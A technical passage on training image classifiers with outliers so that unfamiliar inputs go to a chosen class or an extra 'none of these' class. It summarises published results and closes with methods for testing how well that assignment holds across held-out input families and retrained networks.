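| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The effect extended to inputs very different from the outliers used in training. The network trained on house numbers became better at detecting icons and letters, although its outliers were mostly ordinary photographs. For the CIFAR-10 network, false alarms fell from 14.4% to 0.7% on Gaussian noise, and from 47.6% to 0.5% on noise whose pixels take only two extreme values.

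These results all concern confidence, and Hendrycks and colleagues didn't report which labels the OOD inputs received before or after the training. The results show that training on photographs can change a network's output on noise, and training toward a named target class would require the same effect. They don't show that the output would move toward one class as readily as toward an even split, which is easier because a ten-class network trained on balanced data already tends toward it when the signal fades.

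### Choosing and making outliers

The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. When Hendrycks and colleagues used ten of the CIFAR-100 classes as outliers for a CIFAR-10 network, the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of detection with a maximum of 100, was 78.5. It rose to 85.1 with 30 classes and 85.3 with 50, and adding more classes beyond that barely helped. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million pictures made a negligible difference. The ten CIFAR-10 classes were almost useless as outliers for a CIFAR-100 network.

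Training on a narrow set of outliers can even worsen detection of other kinds. In *On the Importance of Regularisation & Auxiliary Information in OOD Detection*, Mitros and Mac Namee (2021) trained a CIFAR-100 network with a different outlier loss, apparently using house numbers as the outliers. The network gave a randomly chosen CIFAR-100 image higher confidence than a house number 99.7% of the time. For scene images from the LSUN dataset, the figure was 70.5%, lower than the 75.4% published for ordinary training.

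Easily made synthetic outliers have a mixed record. Hendrycks and colleagues used training pictures with added noise as outliers, but the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and was no better at detecting anything else. They also tested outliers from a GAN trained to produce pictures near the boundary between classes. On CIFAR-10, the false alarm rate was 32.3% with ordinary training, 37.3% with the GAN outliers and 11.8% after further training with real outliers.

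These failures matter less when the designer knows which inputs to expect. On the production line, foggy pictures are the main worry, so adding artificial fog to ordinary pictures makes sensible outliers, even if the network learns nothing about bicycles. The fog should be thick enough that a person can't judge the part. If it is too thin, the outliers overlap with legitimate pictures, and the network will start labelling slightly hazy but readable pictures "faulty".

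The same trade-off affects newer methods that build outliers close to the training data, such as SimLBR, which uses mixtures of photographs and fakes. Training on these outliers helps the network learn more precisely where the familiar region ends, but it also raises $p_{\text{out}}$ for familiar pictures, which increases the share of them assigned to the target class.

When the supply of outliers is very large, someone has to choose which to use. *DOS* (2023) says earlier methods picked them at random and proposes sampling for diversity instead. *POEM* (2022) argues that random picking is inefficient because there are so many possible OOD inputs. For a named target class, the gradient suggests that the most useful outliers are those that still receive other labels. At $\lambda = 1$, an outlier with a probability of 0.10 for the target gives a gradient of −0.9 on the target's logit, while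 one with a probability of 0.99 gives only −0.01.

Using only difficult outliers would be a mistake. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave them more weight, detection improved on the hardest OOD inputs but became slightly worse on noise.

### Effects on accuracy

Outlier training often makes a network less accurate on familiar pictures. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured this effect for a loss that penalises the total difference between the network's class probabilities on outliers and an even split. They added a second term, confidence control, which keeps the average confidence on training pictures close to the training accuracy. Mitros and Mac Namee tested two other losses. One penalises similarity between the network's confidence on familiar pictures and on outliers, and the other adds a ranking term and further penalties.

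| Study | Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Ordinary | 94.65% | 75.73% |
| | Outliers toward an even split | 92.72% | 71.29% |
| | The same with confidence control | 93.86% | 73.14% |
| Mitros and Mac Namee | Ordinary | 95.06% | 77.44% |
| | Similarity loss | 90.76% | 72.78% |
| | Ranking loss | 89.01% | 64.32% |

Confidence control recovered a little over half of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a little under half on CIFAR-100. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided most of the problem by choosing $\lambda$ so that the effect on accuracy was negligible.

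Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) looked for the causes in *Towards In-Distribution Compatible Out-of-Distribution Detection*. One is that the two parts of the loss can conflict. Ordinary training raises only the correct class's logit, but the equal-probability loss also raises the logit of any class whose probability on an outlier is below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. This makes the network more likely to mistake the outlier for a member of that class. They also simulated two classes in two dimensions to see how features move during training. The outliers' features moved into the space between the classes and mixed with those of familiar examples on the way, so the network had to give similar features different outputs.

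Their remedy, ICE, classifies pictures by their distance from a learned centre for each class and pushes each outlier away from the nearest centre. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.38%, compared with 95.11% for ordinary training. The conflict is therefore avoidable when the goal is detection. But ICE doesn't label the outliers, so it offers no direct way to specify a target class.

A loss that names a target class is meant to raise that class's logit on outliers, so part of this conflict can't be removed. Training should move outlier features toward the target class instead of the middle, which would put most of the damage on the target's own boundary and spare the boundaries between the other classes. The overlap formula also suggests this. However, this prediction is a derivation, and none of these studies broke down the errors by class for a network with a named target.

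### Experiments that name one existing class

Few experiments have used one existing class as the target, and the closest come from research on watermarks. A network's owner trains it to give a secret set of odd pictures a chosen label, and can later identify a stolen copy by showing it those pictures. In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 plus 200 photographs of house numbers labelled "airplane". The results below are for the simplest of the five training methods they compared.

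| Network | House numbers labelled "airplane" | Test accuracy | Test accuracy without the extra pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 100% | 87.54% | 87.86% |
| Vision transformer | 100% | 78.36% | 77.06% |

A network can learn to give pictures from outside its task the label of an existing class, with almost no loss of accuracy. But Ngo and colleagues tested the label on the same 200 pictures they had used in training. When they gave the pictures various labels instead of one, the networks still got 100% of them right, which suggests that a network can memorise a set that small. Running other SVHN pictures through the network and counting the labels would show whether it had learned a rule about house numbers. This would be easy to do, because the SVHN test set contains 26,032 pictures.

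The loss of accuracy also may not stay small with larger outlier sets. Two hundred images of house numbers overlap very little with CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, whereas a broad collection of web images would overlap much more. Another method in the comparison, which deliberately entangles the features of outliers with those of ordinary images, reduced the ResNet's accuracy to 82.11%.

The classifier's tendency to give out-of-distribution pictures the assigned label weakened when Ngo and colleagues continued training it on new CIFAR-10 pictures without the house numbers. Further training on the original pictures, still without the house numbers, often restored this tendency. In most cases, it was more durable when they had assigned all out-of-distribution pictures one label rather than several.

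They also trained fresh networks to copy the marked ones, using only CIFAR-10 pictures and the marked networks' outputs. The ResNet copy labelled just 18% of the house numbers "airplane", and the transformer copy 27.5%. A designer who compresses a network this way should therefore include outliers in the training data.

SimLBR's gains on fakes from unseen sources are better evidence that a classifier can apply a label beyond the outliers it was trained on. But those fakes belong to the target class, unlike a bicycle or a frame of static. Few experiments have tested whether a classifier trained to assign one family of outliers to a target class will also assign a very different family to it.

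### Setting up the training

A good training set of outliers includes several families that cover the inputs you expect, and excludes anything that belongs to a known class. If the target is "faulty", for example, the outliers must not include readable pictures of sound parts. At least one whole family should be kept out of training and used to choose $\lambda$. Hendrycks and colleagues chose their value with separate validation outliers and kept the final test sets unseen.

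Each training batch then combines ordinary pictures and outliers. Both Wu and colleagues and Papadopoulos and colleagues used 128 ordinary pictures and 256 outliers in some or all of their experiments. If the software averages the loss separately for each group, $\lambda$ has the meaning given above. If it averages the loss over all 384 pictures together, each outlier counts as much as each ordinary picture, which amounts to setting $\lambda$ to 2. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), which added odd pictures to each batch to create a watermark, found that adding more of them makes training converge more slowly.

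Published values of $\lambda$ are only a rough guide. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. Papadopoulos and colleagues used weights between 0.03 and 0.12, but their penalty has a different form and is summed over the outliers instead of averaged, so the numbers are not comparable. A practical approach is to try several values, such as 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and use the smallest that sends enough of the held-out outliers to the target class.

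Overall accuracy is a poor warning sign, because the damage should be concentrated in one class. Two other figures are more useful, both measured on ordinary validation pictures. Recall is the share of the target class's own pictures that get the right label. False positives are pictures of other classes that get the target label. Suppose a validation set has 1,000 pictures in each of ten classes:

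| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Target pictures labelled correctly | 950 | 960 |
| Other pictures given the target label | 50 | 150 |
| Share of target labels that are correct | 95% | 86% |

If the classifier previously labeled all 100 additional false positives correctly, overall accuracy falls by only 0.9 percentage points and recall improves slightly, but the number of false positives triples. A production line with "faulty" as the target class would then throw away three times as many sound parts.

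If false positives rise too far, it helps to look at the affected pictures before lowering $\lambda$. If they resemble a particular group of outliers, removing that group will weaken the default less than lowering $\lambda$ would. If they are ambiguous pictures of many kinds, a softer target or a smaller $\lambda$ is better. Recall can also fall, although the overlap formula predicts a rise. A fall would suggest that the outliers are pulling the target class's features away from its own pictures, in which case the network may need more ordinary pictures of that class in each batch.

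## Adding an extra class for unfamiliar inputs

When outliers take the label of an existing class, that label has two meanings. For example, "faulty" then covers both parts with a visible defect and pictures too foggy to judge. A designer can separate the two by giving the network an extra output that means "none of these". A network with $K$ known classes then has $K+1$ logits, and it trains with the same auxiliary loss as before, with the new class as the target for outliers. Researchers call the extra class a background, reject, abstention or "none" class.

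### What changes for familiar pictures

Bitterwolf and colleagues derived the output that minimises the loss. In the notation of the previous section, the probabilities of a known class $k$ and of the extra class are

$$p_k^* = \frac{p_{\text{in}}\,q_k}{p_{\text{in}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}}, \qquad p_{K+1}^* = \frac{\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}}{p_{\text{in}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}}$$

The extra class reduces the probability of every known class by the same proportion, so the odds between known classes stay the same. For example, the skin photograph has a 5% chance of melanoma, and photographs like it are a fifth as common among the outliers as in the training set. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the network gives it 0.86 for "harmless", 0.05 for "melanoma" and 0.09 for "none of these". When "melanoma" was the target for the outliers, its probability rose to 0.14.

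The advantage is largest for ambiguous photographs. The table gives the ratio $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ at which a photograph loses the label "harmless", again with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| True probabilities (harmless, melanoma) | Target is "melanoma" | Target is an extra class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.05 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

### Acting on the new label

Any system that uses the classifier's labels needs a rule for handling the extra class. For example, a sorting machine with one bin for sound parts and one for faulty parts could treat the extra class as faulty. This gives foggy pictures the same final label as before but does less damage to ambiguous ones. The factory can also change the rule later without retraining the classifier. Using the most probable known class instead would be a bad rule, because it brings back whatever default the known classes had.

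Most studies of the extra class measure detection, meaning how well the extra class's probability separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Detection can be perfect even if the network never predicts the extra class. Suppose the extra class gets a probability of 0.10 on every unfamiliar input and 0.01 on every familiar one, but another class always gets more. A threshold of 0.05 would then separate the two groups perfectly, but the system has to apply that threshold to assign the extra label, because the most probable class is always a different one. The experiments below measure detection unless stated otherwise.

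### Which inputs reach the extra class

The main objection to adding an extra class is that the network may learn to recognise only the outliers it was trained on, so it may never assign other unfamiliar inputs to that class. The same objection applies to using an existing class as the target.

The optimal constant solution (OCS) again gives some reason to hope that inputs whose signal fades will go to the extra class. With balanced classes, it gives the extra class a probability of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ and each of the $K$ known classes $1/(K(1+\lambda))$, so the extra class's logit leads by $\ln(\lambda K)$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the lead is 1.6 for ten known classes and 3.9 for a hundred.

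Random noise images are the easiest outliers to generate. Fan and Yezzi (2018), in *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces*, added a noise class to a small CIFAR-10 network and measured its accuracy on ordinary test pictures. They used twelve selections of training pictures, with five noise images for every real one, and averaged 50 training runs for each selection. Accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 cases, by 0.2 to 4.7 percentage points, and the gains tended to be larger with fewer training pictures. The networks classified at most about 5 of the 10,000 test pictures as noise.

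Adding a noise class therefore has little downside, but Fan and Yezzi did not test whether the classifier assigns other unfamiliar inputs to it. It may well assign only similar noise. They also report that accuracy fell instead of rising in two cases: when the extra class contained pictures of a single solid colour, and when it mixed Gaussian noise of many different kinds. The solid-colour case matters in practice because a covered lens produces similar pictures.

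Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, used a far more varied source, 100,000 unlabelled pictures from Tiny Images. They trained with ordinary cross-entropy, which has no $\lambda$ to tune. But if training draws at random from the combined data, using 100,000 outliers with CIFAR's 50,000 training pictures is equivalent to setting $\lambda$ to 2.

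The table compares their results with Outlier Exposure's published results. It gives the share of familiar pictures wrongly flagged as unfamiliar when the threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

| Unfamiliar inputs | CIFAR-10: Outlier Exposure | CIFAR-10: extra class | CIFAR-100: Outlier Exposure | CIFAR-100: extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 4.8% | 2.0% | 42.9% | 40.5% |
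| LSUN scenes | 12.1% | 0.1% | 57.5% | 9.3% |
| Places365 scenes | 17.3% | 0.2% | 49.8% | 23.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.7% | 0.1% | 12.1% | 13.3% |

The extra class did much better on scenes. On noise, the CIFAR-100 figure of 13.3% had a standard deviation of 14.7 over five runs, so how well the extra class separated noise from familiar pictures depended heavily on the run. A larger network, ResNet-34, was steadier, at 1.7% with a standard deviation of 1.8.

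Their experiments on text illustrate the objection. They trained a classifier to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews (the SST dataset), using Wikipedia text as the outliers. With the extra class, the false alarm rate was 0.7% on longer film reviews from IMDB and 70.9% on photo captions. With Outlier Exposure, the rates were 32.6% and 33.0%. The reviews share their subject with the training data and the captions don't, so the extra class must have responded to something other than subject. It may have responded to length, since captions are about as short as the training sentences.

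### Outliers that surround the training data

Another approach is to choose outliers that are close to the training data instead of outliers that are varied. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) points out that covering every type of unfamiliar input would take an almost infinite number of samples. It proposes training the classifier to give every class equal probability on these nearby outliers, in the hope that it will do the same for inputs farther away.

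*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea in two dimensions, where the results could be plotted. The training data formed two round clusters with outliers close around them, and the test points came from all over a much larger square. The network trained to give outliers equal class probabilities was highly confident about many of the distant points. The network with an extra class gave distant points the extra label. This is direct evidence about which labels distant points receive, but only for a toy problem. When the training outliers came from the whole square, both methods worked.

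Vernekar and colleagues explain the difference by the slopes of the class scores, which decide the label far from the data. A ReLU network stays uncertain there only if classes tie exactly for the steepest slope in every direction, and nothing in training enforces such a tie. Distant points get the extra label as long as the extra class has the steepest slope in every direction. Training may well produce that if the outliers surround the data completely, but Vernekar and colleagues say they can't guarantee it.

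Surrounding real pictures with outliers is harder. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues found that a GAN covered only part of the boundary even in two dimensions. For pictures, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) therefore used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. It compresses a 784-pixel MNIST digit to 8 numbers, so small changes to those numbers can move the reconstruction in only 8 independent directions. The other 776 directions lead away from anything that looks like a digit. Some of the outliers are training pictures with a small shift in one of those 776 directions, which mostly alters the background. The rest are reconstructions from combinations of the 8 numbers at the edge of the range that real digits occupy, so they look like malformed digits.

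The next table shows the share of unfamiliar pictures that each network accepted when its threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones. The middle column is for a network trained to assign equal probabilities to all classes on GAN-generated outliers.

| Training data | Unfamiliar pictures | Ordinary training | Equal probabilities | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten letters | 28.0% | 31.0% | 1.6% |
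| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 84.5% | 87.4% | 4.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, five classes | the other five classes | 73.5% | 55.8% | 19.7% |
| MNIST, digits 0 to 4 | digits 5 to 9 | 18.2% | 21.9% | 23.0% |

Accuracy on familiar pictures fell by at most 0.7 percentage points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra class, because the outliers differed too. The weakest result is in the last row, where the extra-class network missed unseen digits more often than an ordinary network did. Even the 23.0% there was obtained using confidence in the known classes, which worked better than the extra class's own probability. Vernekar and colleagues tested only small grey pictures and left colour photographs for later work.

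### A logit that outgrows the others

Rashid and colleagues removed the need for luck with the slopes. In PreLoad, the known classes keep their usual logits, and the extra class gets

$$z_{K+1} = \sum_i w_i\,h_i^2 + b_{K+1}, \qquad w_i > 0$$

where the $h_i$ are the last-layer features. The network keeps each $w_i$ positive by computing it as the exponential of an unrestricted number. As the features grow, a known class's logit grows at most in proportion to them, while the extra logit grows with their square.

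Suppose a single feature $h$ is about 6 for familiar pictures. The leading known class has the logit $3h$, a plain extra class has $2h - 5$, and PreLoad's extra class has $0.1h^2 - 5$.

| $h$ | Known class | Plain extra class | PreLoad's extra class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 7 | −1.4 |
| 25 | 75 | 45 | 57.5 |
| 50 | 150 | 95 | 245 |

The plain extra class never catches up, because its slope is smaller. PreLoad's overtakes the known class at about $h = 32$.

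The guarantee is that no known class's probability can approach 1 as an input is scaled up. The proof is by contradiction:

1. For a known class to become certain, its lead over the extra class's logit must grow without limit.
2. The extra logit can't fall below $b_{K+1}$, since squares and weights are positive. The known class's own logit must therefore grow without limit.
3. That logit is a weighted sum of features with finite weights, so some features must grow without limit too.
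4. The squares of those features grow faster still, so the extra logit overtakes the known one, which contradicts the first step.

Rashid and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, scaling up almost any input eventually makes the extra class the predicted label. The proof requires the features to keep growing as the input is scaled up. If they stop growing, the learned weights and bias terms determine the label.

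The formula also shows that PreLoad does not by itself favor the extra class when features shrink. The extra logit is lowest when all features are zero, where it equals $b_{K+1}$. An input with features near zero gets the extra label only if training has made $b_{K+1}$ larger than the other classes' bias terms, which still depends on the outlier data.

### What PreLoad leaves to the outlier data

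Rashid and colleagues trained all their extra-class networks on 300,000 random photographs. They tested the networks on real pictures, noise in the normal range, and very distant inputs made by multiplying uniform noise by 10,000. The figures are again the share of unfamiliar inputs that a network accepted while accepting 95% of familiar ones, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Ordinary training | Outlier Exposure | Plain extra class | PreLoad |
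|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | noise × 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 20.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 42.1% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 58.8% | 33.4% | 26.5% | 27.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | noise × 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 20.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | uniform noise | 96.6% | 41.0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 71.0% | 60.2% | 21.9% | 19.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 80.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% |

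Networks with a plain extra class accepted an average of 20% of the distant noise, with an error bar of 20 points. Five runs would produce those figures if four rejected all of the noise and one accepted all of it. For networks trained on house numbers the average was 80%, which fits four failures in five runs. The extra class apparently had the steepest slope in some runs and a known class had it in others, so retraining could change where distant inputs go. PreLoad accepted 0% of the noise for every dataset.

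Correctly scaled images never get that far from the data, so the guarantee matters mostly for inputs without a fixed range, such as some sensor readings, and for preprocessing mistakes. For example, a program that doesn't convert pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 makes every input 255 times too large.

For inputs in the normal range, PreLoad and the plain extra class perform about equally, which suggests that the benefit comes from the outlier data. The result on uniform noise is encouraging, since the outliers were photographs. But a CIFAR-100 network accepted about 80% of CIFAR-10 pictures with every method. The two datasets contain similar small photographs of animals and vehicles, and training on random web pictures apparently doesn't help a network tell the two sets of classes apart.

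The extra class can also take inputs that belong in the ordinary classes. As Rashid and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures more heavily, the probabilities from the plain extra-class method became unreliable faster than those from any other method except ordinary training. They repeat others' explanation that corrupted pictures may resemble outliers. The network could then label a blurred cat "none of these" even though it could still have recognised the cat. Rejecting a degraded picture this way is right for a foggy picture of a machine part but wrong for a picture in a photo album.

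### How the older results stand now

Thulasidasan and colleagues report a large lead for the extra class over Outlier Exposure, but the size of that lead is uncertain because they took the Outlier Exposure figures from its original paper. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained both methods the same way, detection was similar. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) likewise treats the two losses as interchangeable parts of a larger method. However, Rashid and colleagues used the same network designs for both and still found the extra class well ahead, averaging 5.7% against 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 27.5% against 60.2% on CIFAR-100. Differences in the weight on the outliers may explain the disagreement. The disagreement matters less to a designer who wants to control the label, since Outlier Exposure doesn't determine which label an unfamiliar input gets.

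*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a related criticism of Outlier Exposure, that a network with only known classes to choose from remains the wrong model for unfamiliar inputs even after training on outliers. An extra class addresses that criticism, but the choice of outliers limits both methods. In the same paper, Outlier Exposure with photographs as outliers helped a CIFAR-10 network detect most kinds of unknown object but not MNIST digits.

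The most recent comparison strongly favours the extra class. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a ResNet-18 to recognise healthy leaves and four diseases in photographs of apple trees. The outliers were 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, a set chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five classes, then the probability that a random unfamiliar picture is scored as more likely to be unfamiliar than a random leaf. Energy fine-tuning trains the network so that a score computed from all the logits separates leaves from outliers.

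| Method | Accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.934 | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.936 | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 0.923 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Extra class | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Shah excludes the extra class from the ranking and treats it as an approximate upper bound because it had labelled outliers. But Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 pictures, so access to data doesn't explain the gap. The training also differed. The extra-class network started afresh from ImageNet weights, because adding a class to a finished classifier disrupts its features, while the other two methods only fine-tuned the finished classifier. Rashid and colleagues also got better results when they trained PreLoad from scratch. It accepted 6.0% of unfamiliar inputs on CIFAR-10, compared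 with 12.0% when they added it to a trained network.

Shah's extra-class network also gave each class a separate yes-or-no output instead of a softmax. Without any outliers, that change raised the score on flowers from 0.415 to 0.794. The task may also be easy for an extra class, since apple leaves look similar and almost any other picture differs from them. Shah left out the rarer diseases and the leaves with several diseases at once, and those would make a much harder test.

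## Testing whether the assignment holds

A network trained to send unfamiliar inputs to a target class may do so only for inputs like its training outliers, or may stop doing so when it is retrained. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures reveals neither problem. A useful test counts how often the network assigns each label to kinds of input that the designer never used, and repeats the count on several retrained copies. It should count the system's final decisions, after any fallback rule or rule for handling an extra class has been applied.

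### Hold out whole families

New images from a family used in training mostly test whether the network recognises that family. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers in an extra class. The network also put bottles and cans in the extra class. Testing on more cups and skyscrapers would not have shown that it missed hamsters and mice, which are closer in meaning to the known classes.

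Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained a small network to score how unfamiliar a picture is to a CIFAR-10 classifier. A version trained with only noise as outliers scored new noise as more unfamiliar than CIFAR-10 pictures more than 99.9% of the time, but did so only 89% of the time for pictures from 50 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes. These are detection results, but counting how many outliers get the intended label could also overstate how well the assignment holds if the test uses only the kind of outlier seen in training.

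The final test therefore needs families that played no part in training or in choosing the outlier weight $\lambda$. On the production line, the designer might train on web photographs and artificial fog, choose $\lambda$ using noise, and test on a covered lens, real fog and pictures of hands and tools. If there are too few families for this, the designer can train several networks, each without a different family, and test each network on the family left out of its training.

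It is hard to guess which family will be the most difficult. Shah expected cars to be easy to tell from apple leaves, and flowers to be hard to tell from them, but the two were about equally difficult for most methods. With Outlier Exposure, a threshold that was right for 95% of one group was wrong for 28% of the other when the unfamiliar pictures were textures, 55% when they were cars and 85% when they were flowers.

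### What ImageNet-OOD revealed

A detector can also do well because the test pictures come from a different source, not because they show unknown objects. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to separate these effects, taking its pictures from the same larger collection as the standard ImageNet classes. OpenImage-O is an earlier test set from another source. The table shows how much three detectors improved on plain confidence, in percentage points averaged over 13 networks. The measure is the probability that a detector ranks a random familiar picture as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one.

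| Detector | Gain on OpenImage-O | Gain on ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Max-Logit | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| ViM | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| ASH-B | 5.5 | −0.3 |

The gains nearly vanished when the pictures differed mainly in their objects. Yang and colleagues also compared photographs of unknown objects with sketches of known ones. Confidence ranked the photograph as less familiar than the sketch only 46% of the time, and a nearest-neighbour detector did so only 26% of the time. A fallback rule based on either score would send many sketches of known objects to the target class before photographs of unknown ones.

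In another experiment, they ran detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights, for which no picture can be familiar. The detectors still scored blurred pictures as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. A count of labels needs a similar control, because an ordinary network may already send much of a family to the target class. Running the same images through a network trained without the outliers or the fallback shows how much those measures contributed.

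Yang and colleagues removed every class of living thing from ImageNet-OOD because the category labels for organisms were inconsistent, so good results on it are weak evidence of how a classifier handles unknown animals.

### Four numbers to report

The main result for each family is the share of its inputs that reach the target class. This is stricter than the dominance share, which can be high even when the wrong class dominates. The other three numbers are this share for the worst family, the share of familiar inputs wrongly sent to the target, and the number of retrained networks that pass.

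The designer should set the passing level before running the test, for example 90% of the family reaching the target. Requiring only that the target be the most common label would be too lenient, since a network that sends 51% of a family to the target would pass.

Here is an invented report for a network with an extra class:

| Held-out family | Share reaching the target, first network | Lowest share in five networks | Networks above 0.90 |
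|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 of 5 |
| Covered lens | 0.99 | 0.21 | 4 of 5 |
| Heavy fog | 0.93 | 0.91 | 5 of 5 |
| Hands and tools | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0 of 5 |

The first network's average share is 0.89, despite its failure on hands and tools. The covered lens looks safe in the first network but not after retraining. If the network also sends 12 of 2,000 ordinary pictures to the extra class, the false alarm rate is 0.6%. That rate should be measured on ordinary pictures in their usual proportions, with a separate figure for each class.

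### How much the numbers prove

Suppose a trained network assigns 930 of 1,000 foggy pictures to the target class. The 95% confidence interval for the share is about 0.91 to 0.94, using the Wilson method, which remains reliable for shares near 0 or 1. This interval applies only to that trained network and that family of inputs.

It also assumes that the pictures are independent. If the 1,000 pictures are frames from 20 foggy mornings, 50 from each, frames from the same morning will tend to get the same label. With $m$ frames per morning and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the effective number of pictures is

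$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For $\rho = 0.5$, this gives an effective sample size of about 39 pictures instead of 1,000, and the interval widens to about 0.81 to 0.98. Filming on more mornings would narrow the interval far more than taking more frames each morning.

A test result of zero errors also needs a confidence interval. If none of 1,000 sound parts gets the label "faulty", the one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate is still 0.3%. On a line that makes 50,000 parts a day, that could mean 150 wrongly rejected parts a day.

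The number of retrained networks is usually the weakest part of the evidence. If each new network passes with probability $p$, five networks all pass with probability $p^5$, which is below 5% when $p$ is below $0.05^{1/5} \approx 55\%$. Five passes out of five therefore show, at 95% confidence, only that $p$ is at least 55%. With four passes out of five, this lower bound falls to 34%.

| Networks trained, all passing | Lower bound on the chance that another passes |
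|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 29 | 0.90 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

The shares contain more information than the passes. If five networks have shares of 0.93, 0.94, 0.92, 0.95 and 0.93, the next seems unlikely to have a share of 0.50. Assuming the shares follow a bell curve, the one-sided 95% lower bound for the next network's share is about 0.91. But a bell curve fitted to a few good runs would miss the risk that the default flips completely, as the plain extra class of Rashid and colleagues apparently did on very distant noise.

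These bounds apply only to networks retrained the same way as the test networks. If the next retraining will use new data as well as new random seeds, the five test networks should differ in both data and seed.

One can apply the same formula to families, but the result would mean little, because the formula is valid only for a random sample of everything the network might receive, and the families are the ones the designer thought of. With random sampling, six passes out of six would give a lower bound of 0.61.

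### Signs of failure

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Noise reaches the target but unknown objects don't | The network learned to recognise noise, or the objects share features with known classes | Look at the objects' labels; add varied photographs to the outliers |
| Heavily corrupted pictures reach the target but moderately corrupted ones don't | Enough of the picture survives to favour another class | Test every level of corruption; add outliers from the levels that people can't read |
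| More familiar pictures get the target label | The outliers overlap with familiar pictures, or $\lambda$ is too large | Inspect the affected pictures, class by class |
| The default moves after fine-tuning | The new training left out the outliers | Include them and repeat the test |
| The default moves after a change of preprocessing | Brightness, size or scale now differs from training | Run the same files through both versions |

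Failures at intermediate corruption are easy to miss because many tests use only clean pictures and badly damaged ones. The figures below are invented and describe a network with an extra class, tested on pictures of known objects.

| Fog level | Correct label | Extra class | Wrong known class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| 1 | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| 2 | 62% | 14% | 24% |
| 3 | 25% | 40% | 35% |
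| 4 | 5% | 88% | 7% |
| 5 | 0% | 99% | 1% |

The network seems safe at levels 0 and 5, but at level 3 it gives more than a third of the pictures a wrong known label. A lightly fogged picture should keep its correct label, so the target share alone is a poor measure here, and the aim is to keep the last column low.

Outlier training can make a network stop recognising pictures it should still classify. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that Outlier Exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by more than 10% on shifted pictures of known classes. Training the network to assign outliers to a chosen class could have a similar effect, so the test should include altered pictures of known classes that people can still recognise.

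### Testing again after a change

A network that has become more accurate still needs the test. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ImageNet networks that shared the ResNet-50 design but were trained differently. It ran 21 detectors on eight sets of unfamiliar pictures, including synthetic ones that imitate faults such as sensor failures. Average detection improved with accuracy up to that of the standard network, 76.19%, and then declined slightly. The best detector also depended on the training method. The study measured detection, so it doesn't show how often the predicted labels changed, but it is a good reason to repeat the test when the training method changes.

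Versions of a classifier are easier to compare when they are tested on the same OOD images. Suppose 930 of 1,000 images were assigned to the target class before an update and 900 are now. These totals don't show how many images changed label. Suppose 40 images moved out of the target class and 10 moved in. If the update had no real effect, the difference between those counts would have a standard error of $\sqrt{40 + 10}$, or about 7.1. The observed difference of 30 is more than four times that, so chance would rarely produce such an uneven split.

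If developers keep adjusting the network until it passes a fixed test set, they have in effect trained on that set. They can guard against this by adding a new family of inputs from time to time, or by recording unfamiliar inputs that the system receives in use.

### When somebody wants a particular label

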